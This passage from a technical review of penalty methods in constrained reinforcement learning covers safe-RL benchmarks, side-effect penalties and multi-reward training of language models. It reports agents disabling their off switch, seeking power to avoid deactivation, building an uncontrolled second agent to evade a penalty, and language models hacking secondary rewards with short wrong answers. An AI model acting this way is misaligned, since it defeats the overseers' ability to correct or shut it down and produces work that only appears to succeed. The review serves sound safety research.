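Each round covers 20,000 steps. The table gives the average time to safety on five of the tasks. APPO, in the last column, also combines an adaptive multiplier with a quadratic penalty, but it doesn't adjust for sensitivity and its penalty begins slightly before the limit.

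| Task | CSPO | Ordinary adaptive multiplier | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Car pressing buttons | 4.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Ant running | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah running | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| Hopper hopping | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.0 |

Across the nine tasks, CSPO recovered fastest on six and APPO on three. APPO also recovered faster than the ordinary adaptive multiplier on eight tasks, usually by much more than the gap between APPO and CSPO. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to come from having a quadratic term at all. The adjustment for sensitivity may matter more for the number of violations. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on every task, with 13 against 129 on Hopper, but it did not always have the fewest of all the methods. On Humanoid, a simulated person, it averaged 101, while another method averaged 36.

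The methods differ less clearly in reward preservation. CSPO's ratio was between 0.91 and 1.01 on every task, but most other methods were also close to 1. The ordinary adaptive multiplier had lower ratios of about 0.82 on Hopper and 0.81 on Swimmer.

CSPO earned the highest reward of any method that met the limit on all four navigation tasks, though some of its leads were small. For the point robot reaching goals, it earned 23.8 and APPO 23.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. On HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, well below the 2,871 of FOCOPS, which also met the limit. Stooke and colleagues' method did well on several running tasks but earned only 6.4 with the point robot, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary adaptive multiplier it was designed to improve on. Its extra settings may have suited some tasks better than others.

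### A small incentive before the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a hinge destabilises training near the limit, because its slope changes abruptly there, and gives a robot no reason to keep a safety margin. Their method, IP3O, extends the penalty smoothly into the permitted region. If v is the cost minus the limit, the penalty before multiplying is

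- v, when v is zero or more
- α × (exp(v/α) − 1), when v is negative

(This α is unrelated to the one in CSPO.) The second line is negative, so it acts as a bonus for staying inside the limit. The bonus grows ever more slowly and never exceeds α, which is meant to stop the robot from becoming so cautious that it ignores its task.

Hazra and colleagues state that their penalty has the same solutions as a hard limit for any multiplier at least as large as the largest shadow price. The delivery scheduler is a counterexample. With α = 0.5 and a multiplier of 7, it settles at x = −0.07 instead of zero, and with a multiplier of 20 it settles at −0.52 and loses 3.4 points of efficiency. It settles at zero only if the multiplier is exactly 6. The proof fails for plans just inside the limit, where the bonus per unit of slack is close to the multiplier and so exceeds the shadow price. Hazra and colleagues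 do acknowledge in their discussion of errors that the bonus restricts the best achievable reward.

Unlike a hinge, this penalty therefore makes even a perfect optimiser do worse if the multiplier is too large. A smaller α limits the loss. With α = 0.1 and a multiplier of 20, the scheduler only goes to −0.12. For a real learner with noisy costs, the margin may well be worth the lost performance.

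The experiments give some support for this. Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other safe-learning methods on three benchmarks, always with a multiplier of 20. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the running tasks and on Bullet Safety Gym, where it also lost a little reward. On the navigation tasks, its violations were slightly higher than the best competing method's. They set α to 0.5 for running, 1.0 for Bullet and 0.1 for navigation, so violations were less well controlled on the tasks with the smallest incentive.

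They also varied α on two running robots. At 0.1 the robots earned more reward but often broke the limit, and at 0.5 they met it with a reasonable reward. Values above 0.5 brought little further improvement. These results fit the idea that a small margin helps, but they don't show whether the smoothness of the penalty matters as well. A plain hinge with a slightly stricter limit would also create a margin, so comparing the two would separate the effects.

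### Shadow prices in a power system

A designer who can calculate shadow prices can use them directly as multipliers. Park, Min and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates* for a simulated controller of a small power grid, using a month of data from a South Korean university. When the controller chose an action that broke a limit on generators, batteries or transmission, the program carried out the nearest permitted action instead. It then multiplied each violation by that limit's shadow price and penalised the original choice by the total.

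These shadow prices come from finding the nearest permitted action, so they reflect how much each limit forces the action to change rather than how much money the limit costs. Their main use is to put limits with different units on a common scale. On a test day, the controller's average hourly cost was 10,766 won, about 4% above the optimum of 10,330. With an older penalty that added up the violations, it was 13,963 won, or 35% above the optimum. The difference is large, but a single test day is limited evidence.

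### Does a fixed multiplier need careful tuning?

Zhang and colleagues used a multiplier of 20 throughout and report that a fixed value gives generally good results across tasks. *CSPO* argues instead that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large multipliers, and that without them the robot is either too cautious or keeps breaking the limit. In *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) also consider suitable penalties hard to choose, and train a neural network to adapt the penalty to the size of the violation.

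Part of the disagreement is about units. P3O standardises its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action is, separately for reward and cost, so that both have a typical spread of about 1. If the original spreads are 5 for reward and 0.1 for cost, a multiplier of 20 in the standardised units is equivalent to about 1,000 in the original units. If the spreads later become 1 and 0.2, it is equivalent to about 100. P3O's "fixed" multiplier therefore adapts to the task and the stage of training. Without rescaling, one value does not fit all tasks, as Tetteh and Fleming's multipliers for navigation and running showed.

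Zhang and colleagues found that P3O's results were stable over a wide range of multipliers, and that it learned to meet each cost limit they set on the circle task. But they tested only their own method on a small set of tasks, so their results do not settle how much P3O depends on its multiplier. *CSPO* tests P3O only at a multiplier of 20, so it offers no direct evidence on this question. P3O did respectably there on Hopper, which was not one of its original tasks, with a setting nobody had adjusted for it. It met the cost limit and scored 1,255, twice as much as the ordinary adaptive multiplier but about a quarter less than CSPO.

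In CSPO's sensitivity tests, starting its adaptive multiplier at values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar results, while starting it at 0.1 made the robot too cautious and lowered its reward. The ordinary adaptive multiplier was more sensitive to both its starting value and its step size. These tests are good evidence that the quadratic correction makes an adaptive multiplier easier to use, but they have little bearing on fixed hinge penalties.

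All of the methods need some tuning. CSPO uses an α of 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic rule that sets α from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well as the hand-picked values but did not consistently earn more reward. IP3O keeps the multiplier at 20 and changes α instead. In CSPO's comparison, the learned penalty of Gao and colleagues was too cautious on four of the five running tasks, with costs of 11 to 14 against a limit of 25.

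On this evidence, Zhang and colleagues are probably right that one multiplier can work on many benchmark tasks if the hinge is rescaled. *CSPO* is probably also right that this fails when the hinge is in raw units. The decisive experiment would vary P3O's multiplier on all nine of CSPO's tasks, with and without the rescaling.

### What a simulator's cost counter leaves out

A simulator counts every violation, so researchers can check whether a robot met its limit. They can also retrain the same robot without the penalty and see how much violations increase. Simulated tasks therefore provide good evidence about whether training with a penalty reduces violations, how quickly it does so, and how much reward the robot loses.

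The simulated tasks are easier than most real ones. The cost is defined as the harm, so there is no gap between a proxy and its target, and the robot cannot tamper with the counter or move the hazards. Violations during training also do no damage, so the robot can learn in a way that a factory could not use for a real machine. With CSPO, the point robot still had 66 violations on average while learning to reach goals, each potentially lasting several rounds of 20,000 steps. Even its final policy, which counts as safe, had an average cost of 23.7 per episode.

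One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing a neglected objective. A robot had to avoid both solid pillars and hazards on the ground, with a separate limit for each. When the penalty covered only hazards, the robot met that limit but exceeded the one for pillars, and when it covered only pillars, the reverse happened. With both penalties, the robot met both limits but earned less reward. The researchers could see when the robot exceeded the pillar limit because the simulator counted collisions with pillars even when the penalty did not cover them.

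## Experiments on side effects: penalising only losses or every change

Because nobody can list everything that a robot might damage, some researchers penalise damage in general, by measuring what the agent could still do or reach after it acts. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, so it is penalised even if the designer never mentioned vases.

### Relative reachability

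Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y. They define this *reachability* as

R(x; y) = highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. If γ is 1, distance makes no difference and only irreversible changes matter.

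The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(0, R(b; y) − R(s; y))

The sum runs over every state y, and the agent's reward is its task reward minus a multiplier times this penalty. The penalty is conditional and treats every state of the world as a secondary objective, with no tolerance for loss. Gaining access to new states neither adds to the penalty nor offsets losing access to others.

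Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard limit because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, for example, so a rule against all irreversible change would forbid it however high the reward. With a suitable multiplier on the penalty, an agent would break eggs to make an omelette but would not break a vase to save a few steps.

An older measure, 1 − R(s; b), depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability improves on this by adding to the penalty for each vase broken, but it adds less each time. Suppose the world consists of vases that are each either whole or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, breaking the second removes another quarter,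 and breaking the third another eighth. The total penalty for a hundred vases is just under 1, less than twice the 0.5 for a single vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which could reduce this problem.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from it in the long run after taking action a in state s. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

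penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ is the multiplier. The division expresses the penalty as a share of what the agent could achieve if it did nothing now, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel out. The vertical bars make a gain in ability count as much as a loss, so this is not a conditional penalty.

The method relies on different goals having a lot in common. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at every goal that needs the machine, probably including the one its designers intended. Turner and colleagues found that five random reward functions were enough to discourage side effects in a small test world. Their method also needs less computation than relative reachability, which compares every pair of states.

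### Doing nothing as the baseline

Amodei and colleagues warned that a starting-state baseline could make an agent resist changes that it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues test this in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer return to the starting state, so it can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

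The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo a good result. In another test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent may keep incurring a penalty while the vase is whole. Its best plan is then to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

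The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it later. However, looking only one step ahead can miss delayed harm, because a vase the agent puts on the belt is still whole a moment later. The program therefore has to simulate a period of inaction both after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the results.

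Even with such simulations, the stepwise baseline can give poor incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty because it does no extra harm compared with a crash. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. A robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again, but once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door. They suggest that a baseline of inaction over a short window might be a reasonable compromise, because it would encourage the robot to undo recent changes but not old ones that people have come to rely on.

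### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learner for 10,000 episodes in each test world and scored its behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (desired). Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these tests mainly show whether a penalty causes harm of its own. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, and 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline and a γ of 0.99. It did well in both worlds with the stepwise baseline.

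A third world tests whether a penalty prevents damage. On the shortest route to the goal, the agent pushes a box into a corner and can't retrieve it. A slightly longer route lets the agent push the box aside instead. The agent scored 0 without a penalty or with the older measure. It scored close to 1 with both relative reachability and attainable utility, for every baseline.

These scores depend on well-chosen multipliers. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, which is hidden from the agent. A designer who could measure true performance this well would hardly need a general penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable multiplier exists, but not that a designer could find it.

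Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 in all five tests. In each test, the agent should avoid one of these behaviours: trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
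| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, with starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability fails only the two tests it would be expected to fail, given its baseline and its focus on losses. Turner and colleagues think it would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on every change, though they did not run that version.

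The successful method also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model, which compared actions only one step ahead, disabled the off switch. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, then with the discount factor of 0.996 used in these tests, the agent can expect 250 points by disabling the switch now and 249 by waiting one step first. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 point, although the real choice is between 250 points and being switched off.

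### The dispute over gains in ability

A penalty on losses alone gives an agent no reason to accept being switched off. Suppose somebody will switch the agent off if it does nothing, and it could then earn no reward on an auxiliary goal. If it disables the switch, it could earn a reward of 10. That is a gain of 10 compared with doing nothing, so the penalty on losses is zero, while a penalty on every change is 10.

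Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour in their version of the off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, both measures led the agent to disable the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered every change. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, and note that the pattern does not hold in another shutdown test, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both papers, reports that the two groups wrote their experiments separately and got similar results. The exception was the off-switch test, where the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch in Krakovna and colleagues' version but not in Turner and colleagues'.

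The incentive probably extends beyond small grids. In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation.

A penalty on every change also applies to improvements. If a robot builds a bridge that makes 10 points' worth of other goals achievable, it receives the same penalty as for disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty can impede desirable change more than penalising only losses does. Turner and colleagues accept that nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal, but argue that its designers must also remain able to correct it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on Turner and colleagues' method, also keeps the penalty on every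 change, to avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can avoid a penalty on gains. The penalty covers only what the agent itself can do, so the agent can build a second agent, outside its control, that gains power without adding to the penalty. This does not avoid a penalty on losses, because the first agent must still keep its own abilities. The extra protection from penalising every change is therefore least reliable against the most capable agents.

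For a simple agent whose task requires little change to the world, penalising every change seems better, since it interferes little with the task and makes the agent easier to switch off. For an agent whose job is to improve things, it is probably better to penalise losses and add a separate penalty for tampering with the off switch. But the designer then again has to list everything to penalise, because an agent can avoid correction in other ways, such as by hiding in the factory, an example Turner and colleagues give.

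### When no multiplier works well

In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a λ above 1 never reaches the goal. Reaching it ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any reward on the auxiliary goals. The penalty before scaling then equals the total it is divided by, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. If λ is too small, side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

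That search did not work well in SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when agents trained with different multipliers on a side-effect penalty. The report scores them by

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken.

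In a task where agents had to remove patterns, the penalty multiplier made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agents had given up on the task. A linear trade-off between reward and side effects could explain this abrupt switch, since a small change in the multiplier can then reverse which is worth more. It does not explain why performance fell before side effects did, so that agents with intermediate multipliers did badly on both. A perfect optimiser would never give up reward without reducing side effects, so the agents had probably not learned the task well at those multipliers.

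In a task that required agents to create patterns, the trade-off was more gradual, but every agent scored below zero, worse than if it had done nothing. In a navigation task, larger multipliers tended to reduce side effects, but no multiplier made the agents safe. The agents never reliably learned to walk through robust yellow patterns, which recover from a disturbance, instead of fragile green ones.

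Turner reports better results with attainable utility preservation, which avoided side effects in complex worlds based on the Game of Life without reducing performance on the intended task. The poor results of the multiplier sweep may therefore be due to its particular penalty and training method. However, Turner says the dissertation does not offer a reliable way to stop agents from seeking power.

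When doing nothing incurs no penalty, there is a general risk that an agent will give up on its task. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". In its experiments, training with a penalty but no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero on every random seed. The best results came from combining the penalty with a reward for the outcome, credit for complying with the rules and demonstrations of compliant behaviour, while gradually phasing out some of this guidance.

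### Bounding the primary reward

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed limiting what an agent can gain from a large impact. Their objective is

U = u − μR

where u is the score on the task, R is the agent's impact on the world and μ is the multiplier. They put an upper bound on u, choose it so that a score close to the bound is fairly easy to reach, and leave R unbounded.

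Suppose u can't exceed 1, and both u and R are zero if the agent does nothing. The agent will then never choose a plan with R above 1/μ, because the penalty would exceed the most it could gain. If μ is 10, for example, it will accept an impact of at most 0.1. Without a bound on u, an agent that could make 10⁶⁰ widgets might accept almost any impact.

The bound also limits the agent's incentive to make a modest result more certain. If a harmless plan already gives a u of 0.999, no other plan can add more than 0.001, so the agent will accept at most 0.0001 of extra impact. An AI with a target of 15 widgets would then have little reason to take over its suppliers to be more certain of reaching it.

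The guarantee depends on how well impact is measured. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is switched on with one in which it was never successfully switched on. They suggest describing both worlds by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, the impact measure R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any single combination of these facts.

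This version of R is the largest difference between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. But it may be tiny even when the AI has changed everything. If the probability is spread evenly over a billion combinations with the AI and a billion entirely different ones without it, R is only one billionth. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would fix this particular problem.

Naiff and Goel recount another problem case, in which an AI might calculate that its actions will slightly alter the Earth's motion and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A useful measure therefore has to reflect what people care about, which the designer was trying to avoid specifying.

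Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a designer can safely find μ by starting high and lowering it. The AI might do nothing for a million small reductions and then, at the next one, go straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value, since news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI research. One of their remedies is to exclude the AI's intended output, such as a message to its users, from R. This lets the AI be useful, but the message can still be dangerous.

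### Weighing losses more than gains

Some researchers change how the agent combines its objectives instead of what it measures. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested rules that give one objective priority over another. The rule that later work uses for comparison strictly prioritises bringing the impact measure up to a threshold. This can stall learning because an agent that is still exploring often falls below the threshold by accident, so every action that would finish the task can look too risky.

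Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Their main rule transforms the value x of each objective and adds up the results:

- ln(x + 1), when x is above zero
- 1 − exp(−x), when x is zero or less

If two objectives both start at zero, a loss of 2 on one lowers the total by 6.4, and the other would have to gain about 594 to make up for it. A loss of 0.1 needs a gain of only 0.11, because the curve has the same slope just above and just below zero. Like a quadratic penalty, this rule prevents large sacrifices but allows small ones. Unlike a conditional penalty, it also rewards improvements above zero.

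Smith and colleagues compared three rules on four grid tasks from the earlier work. In two, the agent carries bottles that it may drop; in another, it should close doors behind it; and in the last, it should avoid trapping a box. The table gives true performance after 5,000 training episodes.

| Task | Equal-weight sum | Loss-averse curve | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
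| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

On these tasks, the scale of the impact measure mattered more than the shape of the curve. The equal-weight sum did poorly mainly because equal weights were a bad choice. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact measure by 100, the plain sum scored 36.0, 43.6, 43.0 and 40.0, matching or almost matching the best result on every task. The loss-averse curve did about as well with a factor of only 10. When they divided the impact measure by 100, all three rules failed on the doors and the box.

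The rules differed more during training, when mistakes could be harmful in a real system. With breakable bottles, the loss-averse curve averaged 6.5 and the threshold rule 1.8, partly because the latter sometimes stalled. With the box, the loss-averse curve averaged −10.3 and the threshold rule 10.8.

A further test compared the loss-averse curve with an older rule, −exp(−x), which also punishes losses heavily but gives almost no credit for large gains. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold, which never ran down. When gold was most plentiful, the agent using the loss-averse curve collected 413 more units of it over the last 5,000 steps, but slightly less food and drink. A rule that flattens gains on every objective can therefore make an agent miss a large gain on one objective that would require only a small loss on others.

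*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested heavier weights on losses with language models that search for loopholes in rules. The experimenters multiplied only the negative items in each scoring scheme, such as 100 points off for a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. They also tried other restraints during training and found a similar pattern. The restraints narrowed or slowed the models' exploration but did not fundamentally change what the models were optimising.

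## Experiments with language models trained on several rewards

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once. One reward might come from a program that checks whether the model has solved a mathematics problem, while a second favours short answers, which take less computation to produce. The delivery scheduler gave up punctuality, its secondary objective, to gain efficiency. Language models often do the opposite and neglect the primary objective because the secondary reward is much easier to earn. For example, a model that can't solve a problem can still give a short answer.

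### How normalisation erases a small weight

Much of this training uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. A program adds up the weighted rewards for each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
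4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

The division puts all problems on a common scale, but it can also cancel a weight. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, one of them is short, and brevity has a weight of w. The short answer's total is w and the other totals are zero, so the mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × w/8. The short answer's advantage is

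(w − w/8) / (√7 × w/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each of the others gets −0.38. Since w cancels, a weight of 0.001 pushes the model towards short wrong answers exactly as hard as a weight of 1. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones, with no reward for brevity, would get the same 2.65.

A small weight keeps brevity secondary to correctness when the group contains a correct answer. Suppose brevity has a weight of 0.1, one answer is correct but long, another is short but wrong, and the other six are neither correct nor short. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 2.63 and the short one gets −0.11. A small weight therefore fails on problems that the model can't yet solve, because no answer in the group is correct.

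A conditional penalty has the same problem. If all eight answers are wrong and one exceeds a length limit, that answer's advantage is −2.65 whether it is one token (a word or part of a word) over the limit or a thousand. Normalisation removes both the multiplier and the size of the violation, so in such a group a hinge penalty, a quadratic penalty and a fixed penalty all have the same effect.

### A model of the takeover

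Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a single problem with two pass-or-fail rewards and three ways of responding:

- Giving up earns nothing.
- A shortcut always earns the secondary reward, and earns the primary one too with probability η.
- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

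If the total treats the two rewards alike, as an equal-weight sum does, the shortcut's expected total is higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (total for one reward − total for none)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, the shortcut averages 1.1 points and the serious attempt 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, a model trained with GRPO ends up always taking the shortcut, even if it starts out preferring serious attempts. In one of their calculations, the model begins with 45% serious attempts and 5% shortcuts. Serious attempts become more common at first and then disappear, so a check early in training would have missed the problem.

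This failure doesn't depend on the normalisation, since a perfect optimiser of the sum would take the shortcut too, but the normalisation matters when a designer tries to fix the problem by lowering the secondary weight. Without the division by the standard deviation, training settles on serious attempts whenever the secondary weight is below ρ, with the primary weight set to 1. The table compares that threshold with those Li and colleagues calculated for GRPO with groups of eight, when no answer can earn both rewards.

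| Success rate of serious attempts (ρ) | Largest safe weight without the division | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy problems, the division makes training safer because GRPO works with larger weights than the expected totals would allow. On hard problems, it can leave no safe weight. In the bottom right case, even a weight of 0.001 led to the shortcut. Most training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that works for one problem may fail on another.

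The theorem describes where training ends up, but getting there may take a very long time. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, training took about a million steps to reach 99% shortcuts, whereas the paper's experiments ran for 500 steps. The proof is also based on the average update and doesn't account for the randomness of real groups.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

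The remedy in *Multi-Reward Hacking* is *gating*, which withholds the secondary reward unless the answer has earned the primary one:

reward = primary × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. If all eight answers are wrong, brevity no longer gives any of them an advantage. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, GRPO with this reward scheme settles on serious attempts for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A short wrong answer always earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive.

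Gating still lets a model trade correctness for brevity across many problems. Suppose long answers are right 80% of the time and short ones 50%. With λ = 1, long answers average 0.4 points and short ones 0.5, so the model scores higher by giving short answers, even though they are wrong more often. In general, short answers score higher on average if their success rate exceeds that of long answers divided by 1 + λ. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a shortcut is never more likely than a serious attempt to earn both rewards.

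The designer also has to choose which reward is primary. When the choice is unclear, Li and colleagues briefly train the model on each reward alone and choose the reward that changes the model least, measured by how improbable the new model's answers are under the original model. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants.

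### Correctness and brevity in practice

The main experiments trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on hard mathematics problems. Answers could be up to 512 tokens, and those under 200 tokens earned the secondary reward. The table shows results for the larger model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,498 problems kept out of training. *Pass@4* is the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

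| Training reward | Pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Both or nothing | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Adaptive multiplier on brevity | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Gating, λ = 1 | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

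The four collapsed models wrote only a guess, with no working, and were correct about a fifth of the time. Gating kept most of the accuracy and made answers 44% shorter than correctness-only training did. The original model probably scored low because of the 512-token cap, since its average answer was nearly that long.

The "both or nothing" row is surprising because that rule, like gating, gives no points for a short wrong answer. But it also gives none for a long correct answer, so a model that can't yet solve problems briefly scores higher by guessing than by working them out, and the reward doesn't encourage it to practise. Gating gives half a point for a long correct answer, so the model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

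Gating lowered single-answer accuracy by more than one would expect from pass@4: 43.8% of answers were correct, against 50.3% with correctness-only training. The gated model still scores higher under the gated reward with λ = 1, averaging 0.385 points against 0.311 for the correctness-only model. With λ = 0.25, the correctness-only model would score slightly higher, so a smaller λ should protect accuracy better. But it didn't when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, a range about the size of the measurement noise, and below the 31.0% from correctness-only training. Normalisation may again be the reason, because λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain wrong, long correct and short correct answers all at once.

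Program-writing gave similar results. One secondary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the equal-weight sum of the rewards, 91% of its programs exited immediately, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.593 for training on correctness alone and 0.585 for gating. With a more reasonable limit of 60 milliseconds, gating matched the correctness-only score and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

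The brevity reward reduced accuracy less in larger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, reached 57.9% accuracy with the plain sum, 66.3% with gating and 70.8% with correctness alone. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the plain sum was between 55% and 62%, not far below the 62.7% with gating, but correctness alone reached 76.6%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B ended up giving bare guesses under the plain sum, with accuracy between 26% and 29%, compared with 65.7% with gating and 76.6% with correctness alone. The benefit of gating is clearest for small models and for secondary rewards that conflict with correctness.

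### Smaller weights and an adaptive multiplier

Li and colleagues tested a range of weights with a different secondary reward, given for any answer that was a negative number. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. At every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative numbers for nearly all its answers, though this took longer at smaller weights. Its final accuracy was 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for both gating and the correctness reward alone.

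On Qwen3-4B, though, a weight of 0.1 on the same reward worked well. Pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and only 4% of answers were negative. The same weight on brevity failed on both models, so a small weight can work but is unreliable. The main comparison does not test a small weight with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. That test would show how much of the damage comes from the normalisation.

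The adaptive multiplier is a retest of the approach Moskovitz and colleagues used to hold reward-model scores at chosen levels. The multiplier on brevity started at 0.5, rose while fewer than half of the answers were short, and fell while more than half were. Once the model had switched to bare guesses, the multiplier dropped to zero in about 20 updates and training continued on correctness alone, but the model never recovered. Lowering the multiplier gradually would have made no difference in groups with only wrong answers, where 0.025 has the same effect as 0.5. By the time the multiplier reached zero, the model was probably giving nearly the same guess every time, since it solved hardly more problems in four tries than in one. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

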